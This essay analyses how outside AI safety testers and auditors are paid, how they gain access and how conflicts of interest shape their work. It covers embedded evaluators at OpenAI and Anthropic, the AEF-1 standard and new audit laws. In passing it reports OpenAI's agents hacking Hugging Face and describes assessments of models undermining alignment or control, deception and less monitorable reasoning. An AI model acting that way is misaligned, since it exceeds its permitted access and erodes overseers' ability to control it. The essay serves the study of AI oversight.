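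Donors already pay for much of third-party testing. They choose which assessors to support, and the assessors look for developers willing to take part. Donations are useful for developing tests that no customer has asked for, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. They are also a poor way to pay for routine audits of companies that can easily afford them.

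A donor can have a financial interest in the result. A foundation that holds $500 million of shares in a developer would lose $10 million if a damaging report lowered the share price by 2%, which could be more than its grant to the assessor. The assessor could guess what might upset the foundation, so the foundation wouldn't need to ask for a mild report. A donor with shares in a competitor would have the opposite interest, and one who gives because AI seems dangerous may prefer alarming results. Assessors could publish their large donors' holdings in AI companies and decline those donors' grants for work on those companies, although donors might not want to disclose so much.

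Businesses that use AI could also pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest this for high-stakes or regulated sectors, where a group of hospitals might choose an auditor to check the developer whose model they all use. A comparison of two credit rating agencies, cited by Duflo and colleagues, offers some evidence in favour. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, and their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. But each hospital would benefit from an audit that the others paid for, so too few might contribute. Hospitals would probably also pay for tests of medical errors before tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

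None of these payers could give an assessor access to a model without the developer's consent or a law that required it.

### The case for letting developers pay

Having developers pay the auditor has practical advantages. It needs no new institution, and funding grows with the industry, because a developer that releases twice as many models can buy twice as many tests without waiting for a legislature or a foundation to fund them. It also puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. It is also normal; in 2013 Duflo and colleagues, who were not defending the practice, knew of no audit market in which the audited company didn't hire the auditor directly.

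Its defenders say that reputation and lawsuits keep auditors honest, which means that L is large in the inequality. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) tested this at the local offices of the big accounting firms, where one client can matter much more than it does to the whole firm. Measured by clients' sales, no client made up more than 0.2% of a firm's business, but the average client made up about 8% of an office's. Among 2,439 American companies with losses or negative cash flow, an office's larger clients were more likely to get a warning that they might not survive. In a broader sample, auditors also seemed to allow larger clients less freedom in their accounts.

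Auditors were therefore stricter with the clients whose fees they depended on most, perhaps because a mistake there would be the most damaging. A lawsuit over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would have been for more than the worldwide annual revenue of any of the big audit firms. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000, when the SEC was proposing to stop auditors from selling consulting to their audit clients. He accepted that there might be reasons to support the rule, but wrote that there was no evidence that dependence on large clients' fees made auditors lenient. Enron's collapse the following year showed that the fear of lawsuits doesn't always keep auditors strict, though one case doesn't refute an average across thousands of companies.

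Auditors can also protect themselves by resigning without warning anyone. Fox School of Business' *A balancing act* describes research that found auditors were more likely to resign from influential clients, especially in smaller offices. An AI auditor that resigned quietly would keep its reputation, while the developer looked for a less cautious replacement.

Lawsuits are a weaker threat to a small AI auditor than to a big accounting firm. If a firm has $5 million in assets, a $1 billion claim can't cost it much more than that. Larger firms and compulsory insurance would make the threat more serious, but insurers might then refuse to cover auditors of the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability. This would reduce the legal risk for careful auditors while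 still deterring careless ones, but it would require standards good enough to tell them apart.

Developers can pay for audits without choosing the auditor. An overseer could assign each developer an accredited auditor for three years at a set fee, and the developer could object only for a stated reason, such as the auditor's work for a competitor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they certainly would at an AI company. The developer could not dismiss the auditor or reward it with a renewal. Because only a handful of firms are qualified, assignment would be far from random at first, and the overseer might have to assign a developer the same auditor again.

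## Access, jobs and personal ties as sources of influence

Even if an overseer assigned every auditor and fixed its fee, developers would still control things that assessors want. A developer can decide which systems assessors see, which employees will talk to them, how much they may publish and whether to invite them back. It can also offer them jobs. METR has no fee to lose when it criticises an AI company, but it needs the companies' help to write its most detailed reports.

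Some assessors became more dependent on developers in autumn 2026, when they agreed to become embedded evaluators, usually working on the developers' own computers. Syzov (2026) reported in Ukrainian, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that Anthropic compared its arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, who work for a regulator with legal powers, embedded evaluators are there at the developer's invitation.

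Assessors have good reasons to accept a developer's invitation to embed. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late, and that many risks depend on the developer's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Checking procedures and controls is closer to auditing than to testing, so embedding tends to turn testers into organisations that do both.

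### The pledges and the accord

In September 2026, shortly after the public learned how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-like access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called such access "a great idea" and promised it too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also supported embedding evaluators.

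On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the developer time to fix what an assessor finds before the assessor publishes it. This is sensible when a tester has found a way past a safeguard, because publishing at once would help attackers. It suits an auditor less well, because a developer can't undo a release that broke its own rules. An audit report that comes out after a repair should still give the date of the breach.

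About two weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic also signed it. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, President Trump called the accord's four commitments "morally binding". One commitment was to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Because of the "or", a developer could hire a tester to attack one model without having anyone check whether the developer follows its safety framework. It could also hire an auditor to read its policies without having anyone test its models.

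Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It said it would instead show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

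Anthropic also said in its announcement that independent evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the operational requirement would rule out any embedded evaluator. METR's team, for example, uses laptops, offices and internal tools that Anthropic supplies, and could not continue if Anthropic took them back.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

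Two days after OpenAI signed the accord, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Koch and his co-authors, who campaign for whistleblowers, complain that OpenAI gave no further evidence.

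The researchers dispute the accusation in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that they did not leak a story about less monitorable models to the press. Each also had a separate explanation:

- Korbak, according to the letter, tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood while the company was still working them out during an unprecedented investigation.
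- Balesni was negotiating an agreement between companies to keep models' written reasoning readable. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. According to Koch, Balesni was told that he had lost the company's trust by talking too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and asked OpenAI to remove the access when she no longer needed it. She says that the IT department failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes.

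Outsiders can't settle who is right. A company that holds dangerous and valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and it may have reasons not to publish its evidence. The researchers have an interest in protecting their reputations. Both sides may be sincere. If OpenAI was writing its rules during the investigation, Korbak could have shared something that he thought the rules allowed and his managers thought they forbade.

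Whoever is right, the dismissals make an assessor's work harder. Other employees now have to guess how much they can safely tell an outsider, so the three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules. Employees' silence hinders auditors more than testers. A tester whose contact won't talk loses time when a tool breaks but can still run the model. An auditor who hears only prepared answers may never learn that a team skipped a review, because a skipped review often leaves no record.

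### What the assessors agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce had detailed the terms of its agreement three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo described its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares these terms with those of METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

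| Term | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | Six people, from October |
| Scope | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them or their successors | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management |
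| Access | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, safety-case documents and many past transcripts | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask for cuts to confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for cuts to any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Anthropic may require cuts in set categories, such as customers' data and model architecture |
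| Employees' statements | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own independent evidence | The published terms don't mention interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues |

METR's work at OpenAI will begin with misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR would choose its own priorities within that run, and it has provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring too. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train. The main audience for that work is OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for the company.

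The agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal Slack messages where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September tweet an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

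Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing four credible partners. He accepts that the programme may satisfy the White House accord, as OpenAI says, but thinks it falls short of the stronger pledge Altman made on 12 September. His judgement seems fair. Voluntary promises are difficult for assessors because a company can scale them back after an assessor has planned its year around them.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in early December that, according to Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers think it may be unable to reach a definitive answer. A test of one part of training can find problems in that part but can't show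 that the rest is sound.

Apollo could withdraw, but that would be expensive because it would need to find other work at short notice for a team of six, about a third of its staff by Brundage and colleagues' January estimate. It could still complain in public because it had insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo had not had that right, readers of its final report might have assumed that it saw much more than it did.

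#### When an employee says something important

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that her team skipped a safety review to meet a deadline. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must establish it from other evidence or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

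The rule has some merit, because the engineer might be wrong and a company would have more to lose from a false attestation than an employee would from a careless remark. But by asking, Apollo tells OpenAI that someone has talked about the August review, which perhaps only five people knew about. After the dismissals, the engineer might reasonably keep quiet. NPR also reported that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

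Such rules would hinder auditors most, because interviews are often the only way to learn that daily practice differs from written policy. Redaction is also a bigger problem for auditors than for testers of public models, because another tester can repeat a disputed test on a public model, but nobody outside the company can repeat an audit of board minutes and private conversations. Outsiders can't repeat tests of internal models either, and Transluce's agreement keeps the results of those tests out of its public report altogether.

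### The next invitation

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. The pilot should end in mid-January, so Transluce may be finishing its report on OpenAI while the two negotiate the next project. The prospect of that project could affect how Transluce words a doubtful finding, even if nobody mentions it. As partial protection, Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and it can take disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce would be better protected if the two agreed the terms of the second project before anyone saw the results of the first.

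METR's record with Anthropic suggests that assessors don't always lose access when they criticise a developer. In May METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

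The same thing might not happen in a less public dispute. By October Anthropic had made a public pledge, and shutting out a well-known critic would have embarrassed it. METR has shown that it will publish harsh reviews, but outsiders can't know which smaller criticisms it left out.

Testers face this pressure more often than auditors because they need access to each new model, sometimes every few months. An organisation that both tests and audits could lose the most.

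### AEF-1 and the open letter

Assessors have tried to protect themselves by agreeing on common terms. Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the assessor, and the assessor must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular ties, such as shareholdings and people working on the evaluation who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have used the standard, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI.

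The open letter of 18 September asks for considerably more. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

1. Frontier developers should use evaluators that have full editorial control. They should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find.
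2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms. Developers may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Developers should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive such a dispute.
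5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI meets some of the conditions on this list. It has brought in four organisations, and Transluce keeps editorial control and can contact a board committee. Transluce's agreement allows redaction of "other non-public information" as well as intellectual property, which is looser than the letter's condition. OpenAI also does not offer the access or the candid conversations described in the fifth condition. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer. Accenture would satisfy the first condition only if it had no other significant business with Anthropic.

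Many signatories have an interest in the subject, including the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI, AVERI and Fathom and a member of METR's policy staff, who all signed in a personal capacity. Their organisations could gain work, influence or donations if embedding becomes normal. That is no reason to reject the conditions, most of which would make the assessors' own work harder to misuse. But it may explain why the letter covers protecting evaluators more than where evaluators' donors get their money.

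### Former employers and job offers

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) that AEF-1 gives assessors the appearance of independence without the substance. He wrote the paper after he criticised members of the Forum and people involved in it pointed him to the standard. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the main committee of medical journal editors is about one. He found that almost all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, and that it omits the large body of research on conflicts of interest in other fields.

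Bak-Coleman's most convincing objection is that the checklist covers only whether staff work for the developer while they evaluate it. An assessor who left the developer last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

The most serious case involves METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report for the talks, so METR seems to have disclosed a tie that the checklist did not cover. This counts in METR's favour and also supports Bak-Coleman's point about the checklist. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, though, because someone who expects an offer from Anthropic has a reason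 to avoid offending it. A careful organisation would at least keep that person from working on the conclusions.

In the second example, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR. The Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure, but its AEF-1 checklist omits his recent job at OpenAI. Having worked there might have made him too lenient or too harsh, or it might have had no effect. Readers would want to know about it in any case, and disclosing it would have taken one line.

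The third is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and is named as a contributor in OpenAI's report on its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. This resembles the self-review threat, but persuasion and mental health are different subjects, so he may not have been judging anything he had worked on.

People also move from assessors to developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. At OpenAI, Balesni worked on alignment evaluations, which Apollo's pilot will examine in part, so Apollo may have to assess work by one of its founding members. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with a few hundred specialists.

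Job offers probably tempt testers more than auditors. Developers pay very well for people who understand frontier models, and testers have skills similar to those of developers' own researchers. Accountants and lawyers on an audit team have many other possible employers. Friendship is a bigger problem for auditors. A tester's report that a model failed may disappoint the people who built it, but an auditor may have to report that a particular manager ignored a warning. An auditor who has shared an office with that manager for four months may find it easier to write that "the process was unclear" instead.

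OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which presumably limit how soon someone can move between OpenAI and an assessor. Excluding everyone with a past tie would remove many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Bak-Coleman cites a better rule from American heart specialists, who let a panel member with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI assessor could similarly let a developer's former employee run tests and answer colleagues' questions, while someone else interprets the results.

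### Relatives, donors and shareholders

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's checklist also does little about ties to family and friends. In his hypothetical example, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father, who has invested in the AI company, funds the new organisation through his charity. The brother then evaluates his sister's company while she offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts. An honest assessor would probably disclose them under AEF-1's general rule about potential conflicts, but an assessor who wanted to hide them could complete the checklist truthfully.

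*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier essay by Bak-Coleman (2026), traces the funding of the Forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. These charities fund organisations that evaluate the companies. Some people have also held roles at more than one organisation. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

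Bak-Coleman expects critics to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs. Moving shares into a charity removes the donor's personal profit, but if the charity keeps them, it will have more to give away when the AI company does well. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees addresses the most obvious problem, but as written it doesn't stop an outside investor from donating.

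He also asks how people would react if BP and Shell backed charities that funded the oil industry's inspectors. The comparison is a good way to judge appearances, his main subject, but it offers little evidence about whether METR's findings are wrong. Under a similar test in METR's own policy, staff should describe every potential conflict in full and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published that description. METR itself decides what that person would think, so an outside body should sometimes check its answer.

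Donors and shareholders influence both testers and auditors, because the findings of either can move a share price. This influence may be strongest where one organisation both tests and audits, since the donor then has an interest in everything the organisation publishes about a developer.

Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025, will now see some of the workings of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar the assessment, because the rule against control applies only to the developer under assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more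 valuable without the sale.

These ties could bias Goodfire in opposite directions. Anthropic could gain from bad news about OpenAI, while a company that might sell itself to OpenAI has reason to stay on good terms with it. The two don't cancel out, because a reader can't tell which was stronger when Goodfire's staff chose their words. This uncertainty would matter more for a public statement that OpenAI's training is safe than for advice to OpenAI's engineers, who can check it themselves.

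### Judging a conclusion without the evidence

On 5 November METR published its fullest assessment of a single developer, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

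When Anthropic announced METR's embedded access in October, it said it could require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR could say whether it thought them justified. Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so the two may have had separate terms. The November terms also differed from those of the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR said that the text noted any omission important to its conclusions.

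Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is believable, because an assessment of how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain facts its competitors would want. But a company hiding embarrassing facts could give the same reason, and readers can't tell the difference. METR helped by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Full publication would not have ended the argument, because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it.

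On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about an early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

A reader who suspects that METR wants to stay on good terms with Anthropic should treat these two findings differently. Suppose the reader thinks, before seeing any report, that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Of two equally skilled assessors, one is neutral and the other withholds half of its alarming conclusions to keep the developer happy.

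| | Neutral assessor | Assessor that swallows half its alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarming report if the model is dangerous | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of an alarming report if it is safe | 10% | 5% |
| Reader's estimate of danger after an alarming report | 67% | 67% |
| Reader's estimate of danger after a reassuring report | 5% | 14% |

An alarming report from either assessor is eight times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so their alarms are equally informative. Reassurance from the second assessor is much less informative, because that assessor would also reassure readers about most dangerous models. On these invented figures, readers who are suspicious of METR's ties have reason to discount its agreement that the risk was low, but not its disagreement about the threshold. If an assessor gained from alarm, for example by selling safety products, readers would have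 reason to discount its alarms but not its reassurance.

The calculation assumes that the reader knows roughly how good and how biased the assessor is. The reader can learn a little about this from the assessor's past work. For example, METR's critical review in May is evidence that the organisation doesn't accept every alarming claim.

Private evidence limits what an assessment can establish. If a tester publishes its method and a score for a released model, others can check the result. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made a related point about the METR arrangement, that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An auditor's finding that a developer kept its promises is more like expert testimony. Readers have to judge the auditor, so they need to know who paid, what the auditor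 could see, what the developer removed and whether the conclusion depends on what was removed.

NPR reported that METR's November assessment had raised concern about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful models without human involvement, and that some readers were calling for new regulation. Legislators who act on those calls would be relying on evidence they can't see, gathered by a team that worked with Anthropic's permission.

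A second opinion would help readers more than a longer list of disclosures. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, but that committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Another assessor, with no stake in Transluce's reputation, could read the same unredacted report and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. The developer would have to share confidential information with one more organisation, but would not have to publish it.

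## What laws say about who may test and who may audit

Embedded evaluators work under contracts, so a developer can refuse any term it dislikes. In 2026 legislators began to remove some of that choice. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement starts in January 2028 and covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). They check compliance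 and internal controls. Developers must also report what part outside evaluators played in assessing a new model.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a register of AI auditors. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

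Two federal proposals would go further than California. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft for comment in June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Obernolte's next text, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 22 July. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI was backing it by mid-September. In late October, the Transparency Coalition still described federal audit law as yet to come. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends in early January.

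The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) went to a committee on 29 July. If the bill doesn't pass by the end of the year, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The European Union's rules are further along. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying law, the AI Act, took effect in August 2026.

| Text | Is outside checking required? | Testing or auditing? | May one body do both for the same developer? | Ties barred or disclosed | Who approves the assessor? |
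|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California, law) | No | Risk assessment, with compliance audits optional | Not ruled out | Pay can't depend on the result, and the developer can't control the IVO | A state agency designates IVOs |
| AB 1405 (California, law) | No, but only registered auditors may do audits from 2029 | Auditing | Not if the auditor would have to judge its own test | Financial, business and job ties that would impair independence | Nobody; auditors register |
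| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes, for large developers | Compliance audits, plus IVO assessments of the largest developers | Not ruled out | No financial interest in each other; IVOs must be independent of the AI industry | Commerce Department, for IVOs only |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Yes, for large developers | Compliance and adequacy audits by an IVO | Not ruled out | An IVO can lose its licence if it loses its independence | The US testing centre |
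| A. 11636 (New York bill) | Yes, for large developers | Auditing | Not ruled out | No financial stake in each other before 2029, then accreditation rules | Nobody until 2029, then a state office |
| EU Code and AI Act | Yes for developers that sign the Code, with exceptions | Private testing, with the Commission checking compliance | Not ruled out | No dependence on the developer; the Commission's experts must be independent of all AI providers | The developer chooses its evaluators, and the Commission chooses its own |

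### Where the IVO idea came from

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

For example, a government might decide that no model may give an untrained person effective help with an attack on the power grid. One regulator might hire hackers to try to get that help before release, while another might monitor the model's use and cut off suspicious accounts. The government would judge both by results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients kept failing. Clark and Hadfield hoped that competition would produce better methods faster than officials could write rules. Competition could also produce laxer methods,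 as it did among vehicle inspectors in Chile, so the idea depends heavily on whether the government can tell when a regulator has failed.

Fathom, which argues that verifiers must examine models themselves, brought a version of the idea to California. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Under the original bill, private bodies would have certified AI systems, and developers of certified models might have gained protection in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A later version, considered in July, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law includes neither the commission nor the strong protection.

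### How legal protection changes the incentives

Suppose criminals use a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for $200 million. If the hospital has a 30% chance of proving that the developer was careless, the developer expects to lose $60 million. A law that presumes certified developers took reasonable care might reduce that chance to 10% and the expected loss to $20 million. The certificate would then be worth $40 million to the developer in this case, many times the price of an audit.

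That gives a developer a strong reason to volunteer for checks and open its records. But a certificate would give the same protection whether the verifier was lenient or strict, so the developer would have reason to choose a lenient one. Fewer lawsuits would also make the verifier's mistakes harder to discover, because in a lawsuit the hospital's lawyers could demand the verifier's test records. This would lower p, the chance of exposure in the inequality from the discussion of payment.

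California settled on a weaker rule in SB 813, which makes a developer's audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A plaintiff's lawyers could argue that the verifier's test was inadequate, and a jury could agree. A strict audit should therefore help a developer more in court than a lenient one, which gives developers some reason to pay for quality.

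The federal texts protect the verifier instead of the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. An IVO that carelessly missed an obvious danger would therefore be immune. Victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

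The practical argument for immunity is that small firms might otherwise refuse to assess the most dangerous models for fear of lawsuits. But immunity also removes a penalty like the court fine that, in the earlier example, kept the auditor with five clients honest. Losing a licence would not replace the fine, because the example already assumed that an auditor caught being dishonest would lose every client.

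Inspections could replace it. The bill would let an under secretary of commerce order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. In the same example, rechecking a fifth of audits was enough to make honesty the auditor's better option. The immunity would therefore be much safer if the government used that power routinely, but the bill sets no minimum number of checks.

### California's ban on judging one's own work

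AB 1405 comes closest to settling whether one organisation may both test and audit. It bars a registered auditor from any audit that requires it to evaluate its own work, including an "assessment" it materially designed or operated for the company under audit.

Suppose a firm tests a model's biological abilities for a developer in March, and in November the developer asks it to audit whether the developer's pre-release tests were adequate. The firm would have to judge its own March test, so the law appears to forbid the audit. The firm could still audit another developer, and it could probably audit whether the first developer trained its security staff as promised. Much like Sarbanes-Oxley for accountants, the law therefore seems to stop firms from reviewing their own work for a client without requiring the whole industry to split into testing firms and audit firms.

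A court may have to decide how far the ban extends. If a donor paid for the March test and the firm published it as research, the firm might not have done the work "for" the developer, although the law's general rule on independence could still apply. The ban has no expiry date, so a firm might have to turn down audits for as long as a developer relied on its old tests. A developer could also get around the ban by leaving those tests out of the audit's scope, which could leave important tests unaudited. The auditor must report anything within the scope that it did not assess, but this duty does not clearly cover anything left out of the scope.

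Licensed accountants and their firms can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. That code also treats self-review as a threat, but it lets accountants provide some other services to audit clients under conditions, such as the client taking responsibility for the work. A Big Four firm might therefore be able to offer an audit client some services that a specialist such as Apollo Research could not. Legislators probably wanted to spare accountants a second set of rules, but they may have given them a commercial advantage.

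The law also bars anyone working on an audit from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company under audit. This would have ruled out the METR evaluator's talks with Anthropic if METR's assessment had been a covered audit. An audit firm can't assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law lets them apply the day after they finish.

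The law is less strict about fees. Reasonable payment for an audit does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, and the law does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. An auditor with a single client could register, though the general ban on relationships that impair independence might still stop it from auditing that client.

From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. To register, auditors only have to describe their services, methods and qualifications and pay a fee, so registration does not amount to accreditation. The agency can remove an auditor after investigating a complaint. The audit report goes to the developer, which does not have to publish it, so an auditor that misses a serious fault might stay on the register for years unless an employee, client or other insider reports it. Desai (2026),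 in *Schellman CEO*, raises a similar problem with the White House accord by asking who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from stricter approval.

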